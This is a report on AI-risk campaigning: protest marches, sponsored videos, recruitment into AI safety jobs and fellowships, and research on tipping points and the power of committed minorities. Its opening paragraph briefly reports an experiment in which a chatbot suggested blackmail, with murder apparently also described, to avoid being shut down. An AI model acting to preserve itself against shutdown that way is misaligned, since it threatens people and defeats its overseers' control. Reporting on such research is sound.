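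A video's title can greatly affect how many people watch it. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI risk, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly at first. Spartz then found a detail in the research paper that justified changing "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, and the video went on to reach 10 million views. This was not a controlled test, and YouTube might have started recommending the video for some other reason.

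View counts don't measure what viewers did next. If one in 10,000 viewers of ControlAI's two sponsored videos went on a march, that would be 340 people, more than the crowd at the February march by most counts. But those viewers live all over the world, and many will have seen the message as an advertisement they hadn't chosen to watch. The Philadelphia Inquirer doesn't report how many of them signed, wrote or joined anything, and without that figure we can't tell whether a video or, say, a local organiser gets more people to act for the same money.

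Sponsors also can't make a creator believe their message. Hank Green, the SciShow host, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and has since interviewed both critics and believers on his channel. Viewers may trust him more because of this, but campaigners hoping for an endorsement will be disappointed.

### Local groups, hunger strikes and an attack

PauseAI's slower approach is to start branches. Its *About Us* page traces the group to Utrecht in May 2023, where its founder, Joep Meindertsma, put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk. By February 2026 the group was active in more than 14 countries. Pull the Plug holds local meetings in London and runs a campaign in universities. Unlike a video, a local branch gives people something to do between marches and somebody who expects to see them, but it needs volunteers to run it.

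A few campaigners have tried tactics that need very few people. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Police have arrested members of Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco area, for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Attendance is the wrong measure of these protests, because a hunger striker can attract as much press coverage as a few hundred marchers. A hunger strike also shows how seriously the striker takes the danger, but it may persuade onlookers that the cause is only for people willing to go to extremes.

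Most AI protests have been orderly. Police had reported no arrests at the December march by mid-afternoon, according to Mills.

Violence from outside the organised campaigns has given their opponents a way to portray a peaceful movement as dangerous. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a blog under the suspect's name had discussed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those in the industry who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". There is no good evidence on whether the attack put anybody off joining.

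### Who comes, and how they hear

Reporters' interviews are the best available evidence of who marches. In February, Transformer met a musician, three picture-book authors and illustrators, and a man with a master's degree in computational intelligence who did not want humanity to go extinct. One of the illustrators had spent six hours making a flag. Many people brought up data centres and water. Most participants in the November march were young, according to Ciudad CCS. In December, Royle spoke to the group from Devon and to a student who feared graduating into widespread unemployment.

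Most of these people seem to have been worried about their own work, area or future. That fits the message tests, in which messages about near harms did better than messages about extinction. But it doesn't show that near harms brought them there, because a reporter talks to only a handful of people and tends to quote the ones who stand out.

The February crowd also included people who don't follow AI closely. Anthropic had spent that week in a public dispute with the Pentagon. Transformer's reporter expected everyone to mention it, but the marchers who were asked about it hadn't been following the story.

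PauseAI UK says that a large share of its members had never taken part in grassroots campaigning before. If so, they are very different from the Freedom Summer volunteers, most of whom had been active before. Part of the reason must be that joining a Saturday march takes much less commitment. This is encouraging for recruitment, because it means campaigners can find people whom other campaigns haven't reached. But these members may also be less likely to stay, because they have no history of activism and perhaps no friends in the group who would miss them.

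Some marchers heard about the protests through online communities whose members already worried about AI. *You should come to the AI protest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about a march in San Francisco, answers doubts a hesitant reader might have. It promises that the event is legal, that police will escort it, and that "all of your coolest friends will be there". Research on why people joined earlier movements suggests that the last promise may be the most effective of the three, but it only works on readers who have friends in that community.

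How everyone else went from hearing about AI risk to joining the march in Portland Place is mostly guesswork. Pull the Plug's sign-up form has boxes for a person's postcode, organisation, bloc and the kinds of help they can offer, but none for how they heard about the march. Adding one would let the organisers see whether a coach from Devon, a union email or a video with a million views had brought more people. They could also ask the same people afterwards whether they had come.

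## Recruiting people into jobs, courses and volunteer roles

Organisations that recruit people for regular work tend to know more about where their recruits come from than march organisers do. They keep application forms and have limited places, and some survey people years later. Most of the paid posts are in AI safety, a field that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from AI through research, policy and support roles.

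### From a free book to a job

Marius's path to founding Apollo, an AI safety organisation, began in his first week at university in 2015, when someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI smarter than people. He went on to study machine learning, and in 2022 he began safety research on the side with a grant. In early 2023 he joined MATS, a research fellowship, and then started Apollo, about eight years after receiving the book.

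*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* collects this story and several like it. Asya, who wrote the piece, works at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, on a team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to attract and train people.

Most of the people in these stories came across the ideas through a book, a website or a friend, and then joined a student group or a course. They went on to a workshop or fellowship and then a job, often with people they had met along the way. Catherine, for example, found the careers charity 80,000 Hours through an internet search, joined an effective altruism group at Oxford and argued with friends there about AI. Someone in the group told Catherine to apply for a summer fellowship, which led to another.

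BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs free online courses, now provides the middle step for many people. Its courses were the top answer when 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of organisations in the field how job hunters should build their skills (*Survey results*, 2025). A newcomer can start with a 90-minute introduction. The main courses take 25 to 40 hours, and people who want to change career can then apply for a grant of $20,000 to $200,000 to leave their job.

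BlueDot Impact has grown quickly. Its older *Who we are* page lists just over 2,000 graduates, while BlueDot now claims more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 careers guide from 80,000 Hours, reports that nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 or more people BlueDot had reached, or about one in seven, had full-time jobs in AI safety. This share may be lower because an "impactful role" doesn't have to be full-time or in AI safety.

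Neither figure shows how many careers BlueDot changed. People who spend 30 hours on an AI safety course are often already planning to work in the field, and some may have had a job in it before they enrolled. To allow for this, 80,000 Hours assumes, without having measured it, that the courses made each person only about 10% more likely to join the field, which would mean BlueDot changed nearly 100 careers.

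80,000 Hours publishes more detail about its own work. Here are some of the figures that 80,000 Hours (2025) gives:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 3.5 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Newsletter subscribers at the end of the year | 179,337 | 279,037 | 562,535 |
| Clicks on job adverts | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |
| Applications for one-to-one careers advice | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
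| Advice calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |

Applications for advice from 80,000 Hours rose more than tenfold between 2020 and 2024. The number of calls rose less than fivefold over the same period and fell slightly after 2022, so the ratio went from about one call for every three applications to one for every seven. 80,000 Hours has raised its standard for accepting applicants, and it says staffing is the main limit on how much advice it can give.

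80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found a job or other opportunity through its job board in 2024, roughly one for every 6,800 clicks. It thinks the true number could be up to three times as high, because people don't always report back. Its *Half-year update* (2026) reports about 181 new placements from a later survey of 91 employers. Counts like these can also be too high. HIP, which helps experienced professionals move into work with more social impact, recently removed a few career changes from its total because they had never happened.

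The same records offer some evidence on whether sponsoring online creators, as ControlAI has done, is worth the money. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years. In 2025 it concluded that the ads were not attracting promising users as cheaply as it wanted, and it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. Meanwhile, its own video about a forecast called *AI 2027* had reached 5.1 million views. But 80,000 Hours wants people with particular skills, so ads that work poorly for it might still work for a group that needs signatures or marchers.

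### What people in the field remember

In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them for the four greatest influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Respondents named university groups most often, at 25%, according to Asya. 80,000 Hours was named by 20%, effective altruism conferences by 12%, and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky by 11%. About 2% named MATS and about 2% named an early online course on AI safety, but both programs were new at the time and would probably be named much more often now.

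In all, 60% named something that Coefficient Giving's team had funded. The team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, so it had an interest in this result, though the open question made it harder to steer people towards such answers.

Respondents to the 2024 EA Survey, which covers people in the effective altruism community, gave similar answers. 80,000 Hours reports that 59% of them said it had been important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. The share drops to 53% without the respondents who reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. Personal connections came first and 80,000 Hours second among the things that had most helped respondents to have an impact.

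Highly engaged respondents were also more likely to say that personal contact had been important in getting them involved (61%, compared with 27% of the less engaged). For local and student groups, the figures were 41% and 19%. This fits what McAdam found about personal ties in Freedom Summer. However, highly engaged people also go to more events and meet more members, so some of the contact may be a result of their commitment.

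We learn more from these surveys about why people came than about why they stayed. Asya's stories suggest that friendship and responsibility both helped people stay. Adam joined a reading group at Harvard and made most of his close friends there. After two organisations turned him down, Ryan took part in the MATS pilot, sent an organiser a document explaining how he would improve the programme, and now helps lead it. But Asya was looking for people whose careers had gone well, and many others may have made friends in a reading group and still gone into unrelated work.

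Surveys of recruits all miss the people who heard the appeal and didn't join. Suppose a book reaches 100,000 people and 50 of them end up in AI safety, while student groups reach 1,000 people and also bring in 50. In a survey of the 100 recruits, the book and the groups would look equally important, even though someone reached by a group was 100 times as likely to enter the field. The survey also wouldn't show whether a pushy group organiser had put off another 200 students for good. 80,000 Hours concedes in its guide that people who don't get involved are hard to survey. It thinks few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but it offers no figures.

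### Who likes the ideas on first hearing

Psychologists have identified two traits in people who are immediately drawn to effective altruism. Expansive altruism is a willingness to make sacrifices for people who are far away or very different from oneself. Effectiveness-focus is a preference for whatever does the most good, even over a cause one feels strongly about. Many people have one trait without the other, and only those with both tend to find the ideas appealing.

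How rare such people are depends on the cutoff. In a sample of about 250 people who take online surveys for pay, 49% averaged at least 4 out of 7 on both traits, 14% averaged at least 5, and 3% averaged at least 6.

Many people who would probably sympathise with effective altruism have never heard of it. In a survey at New York University, 8.8% of students were extremely sympathetic, meaning that they agreed with a short introduction to effective altruism, wanted to learn more and scored highly on both traits. Only 14.5% of these students already knew what effective altruism was (Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis, 2022, *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA*). At those rates, a university of 10,000 students would have about 750 who would like the ideas but had not come across them.

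*Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA* also reports that 42.9% of all students, and 66.3% of the most sympathetic, said they could imagine changing their career to do the most good. This is only stated willingness, and the sample of sympathetic students was small. Only about 55 of them said yes, an estimate based on the 12 who already knew about effective altruism and made up 21.8% of that group.

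The survey is also four years old. Since then, FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by one of effective altruism's most prominent donors, has collapsed in a fraud scandal, and chatbots have made AI widely known among students. More students have probably heard of effective altruism now, some of them because of the fraud. Students can also worry about AI without caring for effective altruism.

Recruiters who rely on argument may miss people who are moved more by empathy. Law (2026) studied effective altruists and people who had donated an organ to a stranger. The effective altruists stood out for their reasoning ability and the donors for their empathy. Both qualities independently predicted more impartial and effective giving in laboratory tasks, and people with both often gave the most impartially and effectively. Neither group had to join anything for the study, so it can't show who would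 make a good volunteer. But it suggests that someone unmoved by expected value calculations might still care a great deal about strangers.

### Volunteers

PauseAI's volunteers are a small part of its following. An older PauseAI page lists more than 2,000 members of its online server and more than 100 volunteers, or about one for every 20 members. The group doesn't seem to have published a newer count of active volunteers, but interest has clearly grown. PauseAI Global, its international arm, said in mid-2026 that around 200 people applied to volunteer every month. That is about twice the earlier number of volunteers, though the applicants may not all be new or suitable.

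PauseAI Global says newcomers are arriving faster than the organisation as a whole can take them in, although some national groups have room. It said this while appealing for money, when it had enough to last until October 2026, so it had reason to stress that it was held back by a lack of funds rather than a lack of willing people. The claim is still plausible, because PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries, and training a volunteer takes another person's time.

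New groups are also fragile. PauseAI says some of its early groups ended because one or two people got busy or moved away. In Germany, a full-time volunteer now travels to each new city to help the local leader advertise and run a first event, and the national group steps in if the leader has to leave. The French branch has more than 100 paying members and its own paid staff, and started ten local groups in about six months. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a branch that one organiser had largely run alone a year earlier, and that has since gained a deputy director and several volunteers with substantial responsibilities.

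Humans in Control (2026) wants volunteers who can give time regularly and lead a team or project, for example by running a local chapter, giving talks, doing research or recruiting others. It particularly wants students, parents and people in smaller cities or the countryside, and it values people in states that vote early in the presidential primaries, where they can question candidates in person. Few people in these groups would attend a research fellowship in California.

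Humans in Control uses what it calls a snowflake model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead teams of their own. In Han's terms, this is organising more than mobilising. If one staff member trains ten leaders and each leads a team of ten, that makes 110 volunteers for one salary. But each leader who quits leaves ten people with no one to call them. The group says it is too early to tell whether its volunteers will stay, take on real responsibility and keep their teams going without close help from staff.

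### Why persuaded people still don't join

Someone who wants to help may not see a job that resembles their own. Some employers use job titles with no equivalent elsewhere or bundle several jobs into one advert, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), which draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. Training also favours research. 80,000 Hours reports that two organisations that support the field estimate it will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows for other work. An office manager who reads about these fellowships could easily conclude that AI safety is only for scientists.

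Doubts about skill are hard to separate from the odds of getting in. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, written by one fellowship's organisers, says that acceptance rates below 5% are very common and warns that they may demotivate people who should apply. It argues that an applicant's own chance may be much higher than the average, though that can't be true of everyone. 80,000 Hours points out that the most capable people may also be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives.

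Pay is probably a smaller obstacle than people expect, at least for those who get a job. 80,000 Hours advertised posts in 2026 at $90,000 to $253,000 a year, according to Koehler (2026). MATS (2026) offers $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Most campaign volunteers, however, are unpaid. Getting from one job to the next is harder. A ten-week fellowship suits a student better than a parent with a mortgage, and at least three of the professionals in the interviews had left secure, well-paid jobs to look for work in AI safety while supporting families.

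The field's culture can also exclude outsiders. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that actually tested whether a candidate knew the community, such as which events they had attended and whether they used its vocabulary. Someone who has run a hospital department for 20 years would fail such a test. A public health worker who commented on the article had heard from several people that former government employees were too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI safety.

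Most of the professionals in these interviews had come forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems. People who found a job easily had less reason to respond, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### Too few people or too few places?

MATS has published the numbers for each stage of its selection for summer 2026, in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026):

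| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a basic check | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A low acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove that good people are missing out, because most of the applicants might be unsuitable. The table shows that the basic check, meant to catch clearly unsuitable people, removed fewer than one in ten. The next stage removed 1,187, which MATS says it did to cut the pool to a size that mentors could review. Some of those people might have made good researchers, but these figures don't show how many.

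The clearest evidence of a surplus comes near the end of selection, when mentors ranked 189 people and 63 of them went on a waiting list. MATS therefore had at least one person waiting for every two it made offers to. The true surplus of people worth ranking may be larger, since a mentor with two places has little reason to rank ten people. MATS has started running three fellowships a year instead of two to add places.

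This selection process takes a lot of applicants' time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records that one applicant to an earlier round spent 22 hours on the application and received no offer. The general form alone took four hours. If each of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 had spent just four hours, the total would be about 8,800 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

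Jobs stay empty for months even though many people apply. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and a hiring manager elsewhere routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked qualified to go further. Employers told the interviewers that some people with impressive CVs did badly when given real work to do. Candidates complained that selection was slow and excessive, with one describing eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Both complaints may be fair, and some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person.

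The shortage also depends on the kind of work. IAPS, a policy institute, had thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. *Survey of AI safety* includes the view that talent, not money, limits the field, and a plea to recruit experienced people who can start and lead organisations. A shortage of such people is compatible with MATS turning away 94% of its applicants, because a 22-year-old who wants to do research can't fill a vacancy for a head of operations.

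Beginners who want to do research are held back mainly by a shortage of places, while employers struggle to find managers and organisers they will accept. Employers could ease the second shortage by learning to recognise experience from other fields. Persuading another million people that AI is dangerous would not help much with either. BlueDot estimates that the whole field employs a few thousand people at most, whereas 38% of American adults, or about 100 million people, told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about human survival. Only volunteer groups could take in even a small fraction of them, and PauseAI is already struggling with 200 a month.

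The 2,077 people who applied to MATS for the summer and received no offer are better prospects for those groups than almost anyone in a poll, because they have already spent several hours applying. A fellowship could mention volunteer posts in its rejection emails with almost no effort. Some applicants would surely ignore the suggestion, perhaps because they wanted a research career more than a way to help. One contributor to *Survey of AI safety* thinks most of the fellowships work as internship programmes for the AI companies.

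## How small a committed minority can shift a group: models and laboratory experiments

Because volunteer groups can absorb newcomers only slowly, active campaigners will remain a tiny share of the public for some time. That matters less if a small group can carry everyone else with it. Researchers have studied this possibility with mathematical models and small groups of volunteers. Some have found a tipping point, a share of the group beyond which a minority's position spreads to nearly everyone. Their best-known estimates are 10% and 25%. (The 3.5% figure that campaigners often quote comes from the history of political movements instead.)

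### A crowd with one gap in it

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, assumed that people differ in how many others they need to see act before they join in. This number is a person's threshold, the point where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. In a riot, for example, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

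If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the same person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Adding one more person who will act alone closes the gap. Two rioters are enough to bring in the two people with threshold 2, which makes four, and everyone else follows. A committed minority of about 2% can therefore move this crowd, but 1% is too few. A crowd with different thresholds would need a different share, so Granovetter's model has no universal tipping point.

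The average threshold doesn't determine the outcome either. Granovetter modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the spread. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, no more than about six people rioted, but just above that value nearly all did. Polls about AI measure how many people hold a view, not the spread of their thresholds, so two countries with identical results could still respond very differently to the same march.

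Chance also affects how many people join in. If 1% of a city's people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, a random crowd of 100 has a 37% chance of including nobody who will go first. It has another 14% chance of including one such person but nobody who will go second. Just over half of these crowds would produce no rioters or only one, so a poor turnout on one day is weak evidence of how willing the city's people are to join in.

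Friends can change whether someone joins a riot. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting and someone with a threshold of 50% is watching. That person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. The rioters then count as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins in.

Thresholds seem to describe marches reasonably well, since joining is less awkward when a thousand people are already marching than when two are. But nobody seems to have measured them for AI protests, and some people would never march, however many others did. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* separates people who are certain to act from those who might, which allows for a cascade that stops partway.

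### Where the 10% figure comes from

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, modelled the spread of an opinion. Each simulated person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At the start, the committed minority holds A and everyone else holds B. The computer then repeatedly picks a speaker and a listener at random and applies these rules:

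- The speaker voices an opinion, choosing at random if they hold both.
- A listener who doesn't hold that opinion adds it to the one they have.
- If the listener already holds it, both people drop the other opinion.
- Members of the committed minority speak and listen like everyone else but never change their minds.

Suppose a listener who wants AI development to continue hears someone argue for a pause. The listener now holds both opinions. After hearing the next speaker, the listener keeps only the opinion that speaker argued for.

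When anyone can meet anyone, the tipping point is a committed minority of 9.79%. Just below it, about 65% of the population still holds only the old opinion. Any finite group would eventually convert by chance, but below the tipping point the expected wait grows exponentially with the group's size, so in a large country the minority would effectively never succeed. Above the tipping point, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so even a very large population converts quickly.

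The figure is low because people in the model change their minds easily, after hearing the new opinion just twice in a row. When 10% of people are campaigners, the chance that the next two speakers are both campaigners is 1 in 100, and each convert then helps to persuade others. Nobody in the model weighs evidence, remembers earlier conversations or loses anything by switching. Xie and colleagues say the model suits situations in which people lose little by changing their opinion.

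Their historical example is weak. They note that the American civil rights movement began shortly after the African-American share of the population passed 10%. But that share had also been above 10% earlier, throughout the nineteenth century, and belonging to a minority isn't the same as campaigning for change.

### Choosing a name for a face

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on real people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 participants online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people up and showed them a picture of a face, and both typed a name for it. Each person gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's answer, but every group soon settled on one name.

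The researchers had planted some members in each group, who then began typing the same new name every time. In five groups the planted members made up less than 25%, and by the end an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name. In the other five groups they made up at least 25%, and the new name won a majority every time. Minorities of 25–27% brought over 72–100% of the others, and a minority of 31% brought over everyone. In one pair of groups, one extra planted member made the difference between failure and success.

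This is good evidence that a tipping point exists in the naming game. Its exact position is less certain, because there were only ten groups, and the largest minority that failed was 21% while the smallest that succeeded was 25%.

The *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) help explain why the result wasn't 10%. Centola and colleagues used Xie and colleagues' model but had ordinary people choose the name they had heard most often in recent encounters. Assuming people remember about 12 encounters, this rule correctly predicted roughly 80% of participants' choices.

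With that memory, someone needs to hear the new name in at least seven of their last 12 encounters for it to be the more common one. If only the planted members are using it, the chance of this is about 1 in 20,000 when they are 10% of the group and about 1 in 70 when they are 25%. A 10% minority therefore wins almost no converts who could help spread the name. In the model, the tipping point is about 24%.

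The tipping point changes with the model's assumptions. It is just above 10% when people remember only four encounters and about 40% when they remember 100. If they value the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% is enough. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be a universal value.

Later simulations give a similar range for social conventions. In *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, nothing spread when the committed minority was below 19%, and between 19% and 25% the outcome depended on how many of the others were willing to explore alternatives. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) puts the typical tipping point at 20–30%.

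### When the first people to move lose money

Nobody in the naming game had a reason to prefer one name to another. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups in which everyone would gain from a change but the first people to make it would lose out. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members.

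In each period, the students met in pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then the payoffs switched for one student at a time, until everyone would earn more from green. But a student whose partner chose the other colour paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group was choosing the partner's colour. The first people to try green therefore lost the most. The researchers planted nobody in the group to push for green, so change depended on some students being willing to take that loss.

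According to the researchers' model, it pays an ordinary member to follow once the share of people who have switched reaches

tipping threshold = 50% × (1 − b/p)

where b is the gain from choosing the colour one prefers and p is the largest possible penalty. If the gain is 40% of the penalty, the threshold is 30%. If the gain is only 14% of the penalty, the threshold rises to 43%.

| Version of the game | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
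|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Group members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller group | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

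In the standard version, every group stayed with blue even though the students knew preferences were moving to green. When students could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, apparently to avoid the losses of a transition. Most of the students who started a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout, even in groups where the change succeeded. Olson's free-rider argument applies here too, since students lost less by letting somebody else go first.

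Holding a poll helped a great deal, probably because it showed members that others were also ready to switch. Rewarding leaders looks less promising, because it led more people to try green but didn't help the slightly more cautious people the leaders needed to follow them. With six groups per version, though, the difference between three successes and none could be due to chance.

The 43% threshold in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment includes everyone who has switched, while the 25% in Centola and colleagues' naming game counts only the planted members. In the naming game neither name was better, so b is zero and the formula gives a threshold of 50%. A planted minority of 25% could still win because it gained converts.

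Campaigners could try to copy the students' poll by publicising how many people share their view. Quinnipiac's finding that 77% of Americans want companies to stop or slow down might reassure someone who feels alone. But a national poll on AI measures what strangers want companies to do, so a supporter who reads it still can't tell whether anyone else will come to the march. The students' poll showed them what the people they were about to meet would prefer to do.

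### Sticking to a position

The planted members in the naming game never wavered. In 1969, the psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues published an experiment that tested whether such consistency matters. As *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes, four participants and two actors judged the colour of slides that were all blue. When the actors called every slide green, 8.42% of the participants' answers were green. When the actors said green only two-thirds of the time, the figure fell to 1.25%, close to the 0.25% among people who judged the slides without any actors.

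Consistency clearly helped, but over nine in ten answers were still blue, even though the actors made up a third of each group, more than enough to win the naming game. The participants could see the slides for themselves and didn't need to match anyone. The number of actors also mattered a great deal. In a 1976 experiment with the same task, two consistent actors among six people got 10.07% green answers, while four got 40.16%.

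Moscovici believed that minorities change what people think privately more than what they say in public. In a later colour test taken alone, participants who had heard the consistent minority called some shades green that other people saw as blue. Butera and colleagues also cite a review of many studies which found that minorities generally influence people more privately or indirectly than openly.

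Moscovici also made the bolder claim that a minority could change people's perception of colour. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, called this effect "more suggestive than it is firmly established". Later experiments justified their caution, because majorities produced the same effect and one researcher showed that people may simply have looked harder at a slide that contained some green light.

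A minority can also be consistent without repeating itself. In another experiment, actors who called bright slides green and dim ones green-blue, or the reverse, had more influence than actors who always said green. Gabriel Mugny, one of Butera's co-authors, argued that a minority should be unyielding towards the people in power but flexible with the wider population. In his experiments, groups that declared themselves "rather" in favour of some positions generally won more open agreement than groups that were "absolutely" in favour of all of them. A minority that seems dogmatic can even push people away from its position.

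On this evidence, PauseAI would do well to keep demanding a pause while admitting uncertainty about the chance of extinction. That consistency is harder to see in a broad march, where participants make different demands.

### Do the percentages apply to AI?

In these models, a committed person argues for the same position in every conversation and never gives it up. In September 2026, 30% of American adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI for now. That is above both the 10% and 25% thresholds, but few of these adults are committed in this sense, and AI policy has not shifted. In the United States, 10% of adults would be about 27 million committed people, and 25% would be about 67 million. The largest AI march so far, in London, drew about 1,000 people.

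Even millions of committed supporters could face equally committed opponents. Participants in the naming game had no stake in the old name, but AI companies have a great deal of money at stake in continuing. *Evolution of opinions on social networks* (2011) adds a rival committed group to the 10% model. For some sizes of the two groups, the model then has two stable outcomes, so a minority above 10% is no longer sure to win.

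A minority's size may also matter less than how often its members speak. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, found that a minority of very active communicators could convert a simulated population with about a tenth of the members that a randomly chosen minority would need. That is encouraging for a campaign that can pay for a video with a million views, but companies can buy far more attention. Mistry and colleagues also found that partisan divisions made the existing consensus harder to overturn, which could be a problem for AI campaigns because Democrats are already more worried about the pace of AI than Republicans.

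The biggest difference is that in both games the players' choices alone decided the outcome. Once enough people typed the new name, it became the group's name. A public that agrees about superintelligence still needs a government to pass a law and companies to obey it. These models therefore describe, at most, how opinion might spread through what Mugny called the population.

The percentages would be a fair guide only for a group whose members benefit from acting alike and can decide the matter themselves. The committed minority would have to be spread throughout the group, not concentrated in a few online forums and cities, and face no organised opposition. People would also need to meet often. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, minorities of 25–30% did not reliably win within 45 encounters per person, but nearly all had won after 100. Someone who discusses AI once a week would take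 almost two years to have 100 conversations.

Professional habits fit these conditions better than national policy does. Warning Parliament about human extinction is embarrassing until enough other MPs have done it, so a few persistent members could plausibly make the subject respectable. Even if all of the 100 or so UK lawmakers who support ControlAI's campaign sat in the House of Commons, they would make up only about 15% of its 650 members, and adding one's name to a campaign takes less commitment than raising the subject with every colleague. When MPs vote on a bill, party leaders also tell them what to do, a pressure that nobody in the naming game faced.

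## What organised minorities have won in politics, and the dispute over a mass movement

Campaigners don't have to convert everyone if a minority can make a government give way. The size they quote most often for that minority, 3.5% of the population, comes from past uprisings.

### The 3.5% rule

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupying power or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as a success if its main aim was met within about a year of its peak and the campaign had clearly contributed. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they reported that just over half of the nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones.

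Chenoweth later compared the campaigns by size and found that none had failed after mobilising at least 3.5% of the population. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019) gives two examples. In the Philippines in 1986, the Marcos regime fell on the fourth day of mass protests in Manila. In Georgia in 2003, protesters carrying flowers stormed the parliament and ousted Eduard Shevardnadze.

The percentage is the share of the population that took part in a campaign's largest event, not everyone who joined in over time. The activist group Direct Action Everywhere gives the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 as an example. An estimated 15–26 million Americans, or 5–8% of the population, took part at some point that summer, but not all at once.

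The UK has about 70 million people, so 3.5% is 2.45 million. The United States has about 340 million, so 3.5% is about 12 million. The largest AI march so far would have to be 2,450 times as large to reach the British figure.

Mobilising 3.5% of the population doesn't guarantee success. Chenoweth (2024) acknowledges in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* that more than 6% of Bahrain's people joined an uprising that began in 2011 and failed. An armed revolt in Brunei in 1962 is often cited as another exception. Movements can also succeed without reaching 3.5%, as most successful mass nonviolent movements did. Chenoweth now calls the rule a tendency and thinks organisation, momentum and leadership are probably as important as numbers.

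The rule also doesn't show that 3.5% of people can defeat everyone else. Chenoweth, quoted by the Commons Library, describes mass participation as usually "the tip of the iceberg", with much broader support behind it. AI campaigners already have broad support in polls, but very little of it is visible.

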